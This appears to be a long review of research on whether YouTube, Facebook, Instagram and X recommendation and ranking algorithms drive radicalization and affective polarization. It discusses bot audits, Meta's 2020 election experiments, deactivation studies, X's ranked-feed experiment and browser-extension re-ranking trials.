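Only 1% of participants had an experience that met all four conditions and ended at an extremist channel. The same rate among YouTube's roughly 250 million active users in the United States would mean about 2.5 million people in five months. Most would have seen very little, since people without such subscriptions who watched any extremist videos averaged about two seconds a week on them.

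Chen and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. The extension did not record viewing on phones, and heavy viewers of fringe content are hard to recruit. The last two conditions also exclude anyone who had already gone down a rabbit hole and subscribed. If recommendations had led the most receptive people to subscribe before 2019, the study would count them as subscribers who had sought out the content themselves.

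YouTube did keep recommending extremist and alternative videos to people who were already watching extremist ones. These videos made up 54% of the recommendations on the pages of other extremist videos, but were very rarely recommended on ordinary pages.

### Copying a viewer and then letting the recommender choose

Browsing records mix the viewer's choices with the system's, and bots trained on a single ideology do not behave like any particular person. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined browsing records with bots in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. From the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans, they selected 125 viewing histories, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from people who watched far-right videos.

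1. The researchers took 120 videos that the person had watched in succession.
2. Four bots with separate Google accounts watched the first 60 in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four.
3. One bot continued with the 60 videos the person had actually watched next.
4. The other three stopped copying the person. One always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the first 30 sidebar recommendations, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
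5. The researchers compared the partisanship of what the bots watched in the second half.

They call the difference the user's preference:

preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

Suppose the person's next 60 videos average 0.20 and the "up next" bot's average 0.10. In this study, a video counts as right-wing above 0.08 and far right above 0.16. The person's viewing is therefore far right on average, and following the recommendations would have made it more moderate. An auditor who looked only at the bot would correctly report that YouTube recommends right-wing videos to this viewer, but would miss that the person's own choices were further right.

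Hosseinmardi and colleagues found this pattern. For centrist viewers, the four bots' videos differed little. For people who watched far-right videos, all three rule-following bots' viewing was less partisan than the fourth bot's, and the gap grew with the number of far-right videos in the first half. Each additional far-right video widened the gap by about 0.003 for the "up next" bot, so 30 more would widen it by about 0.09. The bots' viewing did not become more extreme over time. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

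Horta Ribeiro, who led the pathway study, also co-wrote this one. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes his summary: "If you randomly follow the algorithm, you probably would consume less radical content".

This summary overlooks that the person's real history already includes videos that YouTube recommended. Someone who always picks the most extreme of 30 suggestions will watch more extreme videos than a bot that picks at random, even if every video came from the recommender. The study shows that viewers' own choices lead them to more extreme videos than recommendations alone would. It doesn't show what they would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing, or how they acquired their tastes.

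In a second experiment, the researchers tested how recommendations change when a far-right viewer loses interest. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, regardless of how long the earlier history was. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still offered a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. Someone watching five videos a day would stop seeing far-right videos in the sidebar after about a week, but would still occasionally see them on the homepage after two and a half weeks.

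These bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days and imitated only desktop users, so the timing might differ for someone watching on a phone over several months.

### Whether slanted recommendations change minds

None of this evidence measures the effect of recommendations on attitudes. Liu and colleagues tested that effect by building a website that looked like YouTube and recruiting 8,883 people for four experiments. In the first three, participants watched a real YouTube video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. A randomly chosen half saw balanced recommendations, with two on each side of the issue, while the rest saw slanted ones, with three on the same side as the previous video and one on the other. Sessions averaged 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the issue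 a week before and immediately afterwards, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it for conservatives by 12, but they hardly changed opinions. Most of the estimated effects on policy views were indistinguishable from zero, in experiments designed to detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04. The exceptions came from one of the two minimum-wage experiments, where the recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and one group of moderates by 0.05, both in a conservative direction. The researchers found no consistent effect on affective polarization or trust in the media.

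However, the difference in viewing was small. Each participant made at most four choices, so a change of 6 to 12 percentage points amounts to between a quarter and a half of one video per person. Such a small change in exposure would probably have only a weak effect on opinion, even if the videos were persuasive. There was some sign that they were, because among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one.

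The fourth experiment is a better test of the rabbit-hole hypothesis because participants could not choose their videos. Liu and colleagues showed 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on opinions, but whether the sequence was liberal or conservative had a modest effect on moderates.

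Together, the experiments make it unlikely that one session of slanted recommendations shifts the average viewer's opinion on either issue by much. They provide less evidence about the effects of months of viewing. Liu and colleagues cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news affected what people watched but not their attitudes. Opinions might respond differently to months of one-sided videos, though. The recommendations on Liu and colleagues' site also ignored participants' viewing histories. For ethical reasons, the researchers avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, which are central to many stories of radicalization.

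### The small group of heavy viewers

A recommender can steer people toward extremist content even when most views of that content come from people who seek it out. Suppose 1,000 people each watch 100 videos a week. Ten of them seek out extremist content, which makes up 60% of their viewing. For the other 990, the recommender doubles the extremist share from 0.1% to 0.2%. The ten then account for 600 extremist views a week and the other 990 for 198. An audit would correctly find that the recommender doubles most people's exposure, even though browsing records would show that 1% of viewers account for about three quarters of the extremist views.

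This leaves open how recommendations affect the ten, and average results from experiments are almost no help in finding out. If 0.6% of participants moved half the length of Liu and colleagues' opinion scale, the average would shift by only 0.003, far too little to detect. Tests with bots that copied real viewers suggest that YouTube's recommendations are milder than heavy viewers' own choices, but more than half of the recommendations beside an extremist video still lead to similar material. These might keep some people watching who would otherwise stop.

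Removing these recommendations might also achieve little. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research on the closure of Parler, a right-wing social network, which found that its users replaced its conspiratorial content with similar content elsewhere. A direct test would remove the recommendations for a random half of heavy viewers and follow both halves across the web for months. Outside researchers would struggle to find enough participants. In the panel of nearly 88,000 people, only 90 of those who watched enough YouTube to be included were heavy viewers of far-right videos. YouTube could identify such viewers from its own records and remove the recommendations for a random half of them, but it would need surveys to learn whether their opinions changed and browsing data from elsewhere to learn where they went.

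## Experiments that switch the algorithm off or on

During the 2020 American presidential election, Meta and outside academics ran several randomized experiments on Facebook and Instagram users' feeds. The experiments greatly changed what people saw but hardly changed their attitudes. In 2023 an independent team ran an experiment on X that switched ranking off for some users and on for others who had been using a chronological feed. Some opinions shifted among the people whose ranking was switched on.

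### Three changes to Facebook feeds

Meta recruited participants through invitations at the top of their feeds in August and September 2020. They took up to five surveys, and the changes to their feeds lasted from 24 September to 23 December, seven weeks past election day. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) describes an agreement under which Meta could veto a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor results. Michael Wagner, a professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

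Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led two of the experiments. In one, they gave random groups of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. The Facebook part covered about 23,000 people. In the other, they removed reshares (posts passed on from another account) from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users. They drew participants for the reshare experiment from 193,880 users who had agreed to take part, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation.

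*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the third experiment, which included 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed. An internal classifier scored each user's politics from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each page or group received the average score of its audience. Sources that clearly leaned the opposite way from the user counted as cross-cutting.

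| Facebook feed | Unchanged | Chronological | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Posts from cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Change in political posts | – | +15% | almost −20% | slight fall |
| Change in posts from untrustworthy sources | – | +69% | −31% | −28% |

The last row is only roughly comparable, because Nyhan and colleagues' measure of untrustworthy sources covered 0.8% of posts and the other two experiments' measure covered 2.6%. The chronological feed also cut uncivil posts on Facebook by 43%, from a starting share of about 3.2%, but did not reduce them on Instagram. The Facebook result fits audits that found X's ranking favours hostility. People with a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform than those with a ranked one.

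None of the three changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization or on people's positions on issues. But removing reshares left participants knowing less about the news, because much of the political news they saw, from both reliable and unreliable outlets, had come through reshares.

These are fairly precise null results. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight attitudes they had named in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. If ratings on a feeling thermometer have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, that is a change of 3 degrees. They also tested for effects in subgroups, such as strong partisans and people who had previously seen mostly like-minded posts, and none of the 272 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

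The changes to the feeds look smaller when counted in political posts. The average participant with an unchanged feed saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average participant in the treatment group saw 255, with 92 from like-minded sources. Political posts made up about 13.5% of participants' feeds, so if they were equally common among the removed posts, the treatment removed about seven like-minded political posts a day. More of the replacement posts came from neutral sources than from cross-cutting ones. Participants also reacted more often to the like-minded posts that remained, and they still had television, friends and other websites.

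In the chronological experiment, participants saw fewer insults but more political content and more untrustworthy sources, so a null result could also be the sum of a small improvement and a small deterioration.

Later papers from the same project report more null results. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that cut posts from untrustworthy sources by about 70% on both platforms. It had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had been seeing many such posts. This result bears on the argument about small groups of heavy viewers on YouTube, because an effect confined to such a group would have been more likely to appear among these people than in an average over all users. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports no detectable effects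 from removing political advertisements for six weeks, in experiments with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

### Sixty-three emergency changes

Meta altered Facebook's ranked feed while Guess and colleagues were comparing it with a chronological one. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes when they stated that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Readers could easily take that figure as a description of Facebook's ranking in general.

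Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to count views of news articles before, during and after the experiment. From election day until early March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy news was about 24% lower than at other times. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference that Guess and colleagues found.

By a rough estimate, the emergency changes would account for only part of the 41% difference in untrustworthy content between the ranked and chronological feeds. If the chronological feed's share of such content is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was 59. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, ordinary ranking would have produced a share of about 78, which is 22% less than the chronological feed's. If they had lowered it only during the 51 days from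 election day onwards, ordinary ranking would have produced about 68, or 32% less.

This estimate mixes two definitions of "untrustworthy", and Bagchi and colleagues list further uncertainties in their own figure. The periods do not match exactly, and a surge in false claims about the election could have affected the size of the drop. Another paper from the Meta project does suggest that the emergency measures had a strong effect. According to Iyer, it found that views of widely reshared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, at about the time Meta was introducing the measures.

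Guess and colleagues cautioned that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that the problem is more serious, because the ranking used for comparison changed partway through the study. They add that platforms do not announce such changes, so a company could in principle improve its ranking while researchers are studying it.

The dispute is mainly about misinformation, but it also matters for the results on polarization. The chronological experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had temporarily cleaned up. A comparison with Facebook's usual ranking might have shown different effects on attitudes. The experiments on reshares and like-minded sources are less open to this objection, because in each of them both groups had ranked feeds and were subject to the emergency changes.

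### Paying people to leave

Other researchers have paid people to deactivate their accounts. Deactivation removes everything on the platform, including the ranking, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of ranking. But it is a much larger change than reordering a feed.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had people leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Participants became less politically polarized, knew less about the news and were happier. In a similar experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019, however, people who left Facebook during the week in which the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide became more hostile towards other ethnic groups. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, report a possible explanation from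 the Bosnian study, which is that people who stayed on Facebook may have seen members of other groups express regret, while those who left talked mostly with their own group.

Arceneaux and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,246 people during the 2022 French presidential election and found no overall effect on political or social polarization. Compliance may have been poor, since only a little over a third of the people who were supposed to stay off Facebook said they hadn't looked at their feed at all. However, some may have thought the question was about their normal habits.

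The largest deactivation study, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason, 2024), was part of the Meta project and recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid a random 27% to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the vote and the rest to stay off for one week. Affective polarization fell by 0.03 SD on each platform, which was not significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. For Facebook, the data are compatible with effects ranging from no change to a fall of 0.06 SD.

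If six weeks without Facebook reduce affective polarization by at most 0.06 SD, six weeks with a different ranking probably wouldn't reduce it much more. A larger effect is possible, though, because leaving Facebook also removes whatever on the platform brings people together, as the Bosnian result suggests, and that loss could partly offset the benefit of escaping a harmful ranking.

### Switching X's ranking on

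All these experiments took something away from people who already had it. Gauthier and colleagues tested switching the algorithm both off and on, using X in the summer of 2023. They did not need the company's help, because any user could choose between the ranked "For you" tab and the chronological "Following" tab. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. After a first survey in July, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed both surveys, of whom 46% were Democrats and 21% Republicans. About 85% said they had kept to the assigned tab always or most of the time.

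Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological feed. Random assignment split the ranked-feed users into two groups of about 1,900 people each and the chronological-feed users into two groups of about 600 each.

| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
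| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has a negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the ranking on made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize Republican issues such as inflation, immigration and crime (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points more likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky negatively (1.8 to 13.0). These intervals, which show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, are wide. When Gauthier and colleagues combined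 all the questions on policy and current events into one index, it moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If ranking had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand.

Switching the ranking off changed each of these opinions by about a point or less, and none of the changes was significant. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that the team had expected some effect on attitudes, but not one so clearly one-directional.

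Switching ranking on or off did not affect partisanship or affective polarization. The combined measure moved by −0.004 SD when ranking was switched on and 0.002 SD when it was switched off. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may need much longer than a few weeks to change. The sample's composition may also matter, because the combined measure covers only 3,337 participants, 2,278 of them Democrats, whose policy opinions also barely responded.

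The shift in policy opinions came mostly from Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to compare subgroups reliably. If the pattern is real, switching on the ranking increased ideological polarization, because one side moved away from the other, but did not increase affective polarization.

### What the ranking put in front of people

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two tabs. A language model then labelled the posts by political leaning and by type of account.

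| Share of posts | Chronological | Ranked | Estimated difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +2.9 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +1.0 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +5.9 |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | −15.5 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +9.1 |

The estimated differences come from comparing each person's two tabs, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the averages. Liberal posts remained almost twice as common as conservative ones in the ranked feed, as expected in a sample with so many Democrats. The largest political change was that ranking removed more than half of the posts from news outlets and replaced them with posts by activists and entertainers. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

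The changes in people's feeds don't match the changes in their opinions well. Ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% among Democrats, whose opinions didn't change, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and independents, whose opinions did. Gauthier and colleagues think that conservative messages more easily persuade people already inclined towards them. Ranking also promoted activists from the reader's own side more strongly than those from the other side, so Republicans may have responded more to hearing more from activists they agreed with than to the overall balance of their feeds.

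### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Suppose someone on a chronological feed follows 100 accounts, two of them run by conservative activists. Switching to the ranked feed introduces the person to more of these activists, and they follow three, raising the number from two to five. The number stays at five if they return to the chronological feed, because switching feeds doesn't unfollow accounts. An experiment that only switches ranking off would therefore compare five with five and find no effect.

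To check this, the researchers collected the lists of accounts followed by 2,387 participants. People who had switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly conservative activists, than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. They were no more likely to follow liberal accounts. Even in their chronological tabs, posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common than in the tabs of people who had never switched. No such difference had existed before the experiment. People who switched ranking off did not significantly change which accounts they followed.

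This is good evidence that using a ranked feed changes what people later see in the chronological one, but it may not account for the whole shift in opinion. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, while the share with a negative view of Zelensky rose by 7.4. New followers could therefore explain at most half of the second increase, though people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more and changed their minds too. Reading the ranked feed for seven weeks presumably also changed some opinions directly.

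The experiment also does not show that followed accounts keep opinions in place. People might hold on to an opinion once they have formed it, even if they never see another post on the subject. To separate these explanations, researchers could switch people to the ranked feed for seven weeks, switch them back, and remove the newly followed accounts for a random half of the participants.

### Testing the asymmetry

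The effects in two groups do not necessarily differ just because only one is significant. If switching the algorithm off simply reversed the effect of switching it on, the two effects would add up to zero. For the index of all opinions, the published estimates add up to 0.14 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.10, so a simple reversal is unlikely. For the question about Trump, they add up to 4.5 points, with a margin of about 5.4, so a reversal remains possible.

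The asymmetry could also reflect differences between the people in the two experiments. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, since the ranked feed is the default. They were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated (63% against 56%), and they used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that reweighting can't remove differences they did not measure. Someone who changes a default may want more control over what they read, and may also react differently to losing that control when moved to a ranked feed.

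Many of these people had probably used the ranked feed before giving it up. This counts somewhat against the idea that first exposure has a lasting effect, because they should already have been affected. But people who left the ranked feed early may have followed few accounts from it, or the feed may have changed since they left. An experiment on new users would avoid the problem of earlier exposure.

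After seven weeks, average opinions were similar in three of the four groups and differed only among the people who stayed on the chronological feed. Ranking could produce this pattern if its effects last and seven weeks is enough for newcomers to catch up with long-standing users. The same pattern would also appear if the group of about 600 who stayed on the chronological feed happened to be unusually liberal. The researchers could not check whether individuals had changed their answers, because they asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second survey. Several of the results fall just within the usual 5% threshold for significance, with P values between 0.022 and 0.025. They all depend on the same comparison group, so they support each other less than results from separate experiments would.

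Some of the evidence counts against a chance difference. The first survey measured partisanship and feelings towards the parties, and the randomly assigned groups were balanced on both. Adjusting for these and other characteristics hardly changed the results. X's ranking probably moved some opinions to the right, but the effect could be anywhere from very small to fairly large. Repeating the experiment with more people who start on the chronological feed would narrow that range.

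Repeating the experiment would mean studying a platform that has changed. The original took place less than a year after Elon Musk bought X and about a year before he endorsed Trump, and X has since replaced its ranking model. A platform that amplified both camps' activists equally might push its users apart without shifting the average opinion, and an experiment that measured only average opinion would not detect this.

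### How to read a null result

Gauthier and colleagues use the asymmetry they found to reinterpret the Meta experiments. If Facebook's ranking had already shaped whom people followed and what they believed, switching them to a chronological feed in the autumn of 2020 might not have changed either. Nyhan and colleagues, whose experiment for ethical reasons only reduced like-minded content, similarly suggested that the harm from increasing it might be greater than the benefit from reducing it.

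This argument can't explain every null result, because it requires switching ranking on to have an effect that switching it off does not undo. The experiment on X found evidence of that for policy opinions, but it found no effect on affective polarization in either direction. Trials that directly changed how many hostile posts people saw on X have changed affective polarization. The difference in hostility between a ranked and a chronological feed may be too small, or too mixed with other changes, to have the same effect within weeks.

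The experiments' short duration also limits what they can show. AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* calls it unsurprising that people did not report significant changes in their attitudes after so short a period. How much this matters depends on how fast attitudes respond. Suppose years of one-sided feeds have raised affective polarization by 0.3 SD, and the effect starts to fade once the feed changes. If 10% of the remaining effect fades each month, polarization falls by 0.08 SD in three months. Nyhan and colleagues would have noticed that, since their sample could detect a change of about 0.02 SD. If only 2% fades each month, polarization falls by 0.018 SD in three months, and they would probably have missed it.

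The Meta experiments therefore rule out a sizeable effect that is fast and reversible in the average participant. If ranking sustained hostility between the camps from day to day, and people's feelings recovered once it stopped, three months should have been enough to show the recovery. A law or a setting that gives people a chronological feed is unlikely to reduce polarization within a single election campaign, and on Facebook they would probably see more untrustworthy content.

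These experiments also changed the feeds of only a small part of each network. Iyer notes that participants with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Comparing the two groups therefore measures only how a person's own feed affects that person's attitudes. Switching the ranking off for everybody would also affect attitudes by changing what other people write and share. The data from 2020 and 2023 don't show the size or direction of this second effect.

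To estimate s, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly follow one another, such as all users in some regions but not in others. Even then, national politicians and media would keep writing for the ranked feeds that most of their audience still saw.

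## Field trials that re-rank people's own feeds

Some researchers have changed one feature of people's own feeds, such as how high hostile posts appear, rather than switching ranking off or on. They then asked people how they felt about the other party. Both main trials found a small drop in affective polarization.

### Changing a feed without the platform's help

Researchers usually need a platform's cooperation to experiment on its features, and platforms rarely give it, as Tucker and Allen (2025) note in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*. A browser extension, a small program added to a browser such as Chrome, lets researchers run such experiments without that cooperation.

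1. The participant opens a feed, and the platform's server sends a batch of posts.
2. The extension intercepts the batch before the browser displays it and sends the text to the researchers' server.
3. A language model scores each post for whatever the researchers want to increase or reduce.
4. The server sends back a new order, and the participant sees the posts in the platform's usual layout.

People in the control group install the same extension but see their posts in the original order. The researchers delay everyone's feed by the same amount, so a slower feed can't explain a difference between the groups.

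The method does not work in phone apps, where most people use social media. Researchers also receive only the posts the platform sends, so they can move a hostile post down the feed but must get any additional posts from another source.

### A week with fewer or more hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used such an extension on X in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. The extension only recorded their feeds for three days, then changed them for the next seven.

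A language model counted how many of eight attitudes each political post expressed:

- dislike of the opposing party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep away from the other side socially
- biased judgement of politically charged facts

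A post that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile. A post that called the other party's voters liars, accused them of stealing an election they had clearly won, and demanded that nobody ever work with them would probably count, while one that only called the party's leader a fool probably would not.

A third of the political posts that participants saw in the first three days met the threshold. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of everything they saw, or about 17 of the average participant's 158 posts a day.

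Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts so far down the feed that participants rarely reached them. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds that matched the participant's own politics. The table gives figures from the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The published paper describes both changes in warmth as more than two degrees.

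| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen, compared with control group | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the out-party after the experiment (degrees) | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the out-party while scrolling (degrees) | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
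| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The intervals are wide, so the effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could be anywhere from almost nothing to about four degrees. But the two experiments moved warmth in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. About three quarters of the participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

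Anger and sadness changed during the experiment, but a survey the day after the intervention ended found no significant difference in either. The difference in warmth was still there, but nobody knows how long it lasted after that. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, says in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effects might fade or build up over time.

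The two experiments shifted warmth by similar amounts, although the first changed exposure about four times as much as the second. This could be chance. The inserted posts also came from the reader's own side and, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, were more hostile than average. Readers grew colder after seeing more of these posts, whereas people in Araújo's model harden when they meet opposing opinions in the feed.

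The trial shows that hostile posts affect people's feelings, but it doesn't show how much of that effect comes from X's ranking. The extension removed nearly all hostile posts from view, not just those that ranking had added. Morosini and colleagues found toxic posts 39% more common in X's ranked feed than in the chronological one, so switching to the chronological feed would remove about 28% of them. If the same holds for hostile posts, and warmth changes in proportion to exposure, the switch would warm feelings by roughly 0.6 degrees. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization when they switched X's ranking off, but they could easily have missed an effect that small.

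Effects may also shrink outside the laboratory. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) tested a similar scoring method on a feed they had assembled. After about five minutes, people whose feed ranked such posts lower scored 69.3 for partisan animosity, compared with 74.8 for people with an engagement-based feed. The 5.5-point difference is more than twice what a week of re-ranking achieved on X, where people see their own mix of political and other posts.

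### Five rankings on three platforms

Piccardi and colleagues tested one change on one platform for a week. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025, with 9,386 participants. Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers, and the organizers chose the other two.

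The organizers' choices only reorder posts and comments. Uprank Bridging sorts them by the average of six scores, for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The scores come from Perspective, a set of text classifiers made by Google's Jigsaw unit, which partly funded the tests of these two rankings. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic subtracts two penalties from the same average:

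score = b − ½m − ½t

Here b is the average of the six scores, m measures fearmongering, stereotyping and outrage, and t measures toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a furious story about a hospital bill has b = 0.4, m = 0.6 and t = 0.5, while a bland thank-you note has b = 0.2, m = 0.1 and t = 0. Uprank Bridging puts the story first (0.4 to 0.2), but the version with penalties puts the note first (0.15 to −0.15). Both rankings moved posts by an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

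The three competition winners bring in posts from outside the feed. Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict expectations about the parties, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration. GPT-4o selects these posts. Diverse Approval replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that a smaller language model predicts both average Republicans and average Democrats will value. This is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree. However, it uses predicted rather than real approval, and the researchers did not systematically check the predictions. Add News inserts posts from 95 reliable outlets with a range of political leanings, matched to topics the user already sees. It removes no posts, and the added ones make up at most 15% of the feed.

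The researchers had planned in advance to pool all five rankings, which together lowered affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The index combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. The average 40-degree gap between in-party and out-party ratings shrank by about 1.5 degrees. In the table, † marks results with P < 0.05.

| Ranking | Affective polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
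|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

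Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. Even Add News did not improve people's knowledge. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

Reordering posts reduced polarization significantly only when the ranking also penalized outrage and toxicity. This fits Piccardi and colleagues' result, but the rankings with and without the penalties did not differ significantly, so the penalties may not explain the reduction. Add News reduced polarization about as much without demoting any particular kind of post. Gauthier and colleagues had found that X's ranking removed more than half of the posts from news outlets, so on X, Add News may have partly restored those posts.

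An older experiment with news had a similar effect. In *Social media, news consumption, and polarization*, Levy (2021) asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the opposing side, and affective polarization fell by 0.03 SD, or 0.96 degrees, according to Stray and colleagues. Add News doesn't require users to subscribe to anything. It also draws half its posts from moderate sources and a quarter from each side, so news does not have to come from opponents to have this effect.

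### How firm and how large the effect is

The evidence for the pooled effect is not strong. The confidence interval for the index runs from about −0.051 to −0.003 SD, and the P value is about 0.02. The study had ten primary outcomes, and a strict correction for testing that many would require a P value below 0.005. The 1.5-degree change in the party gap is not significant by itself at the 5% level. But affective polarization was a central outcome from the start, and all five rankings moved it in the same direction, though they shared one control group.

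The 1.5 degrees in Stray and colleagues' larger study include changes in warmth towards both parties, while the 2.1 degrees in the trial on X are a change in warmth towards the out-party alone. Stray and colleagues nonetheless compare the two figures and suggest that this line of research may be producing replicable results. Roughly half of the change in their index came from people cooling towards their own party. If the thermometer ratings split the same way, warmth towards the out-party rose by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect on X.

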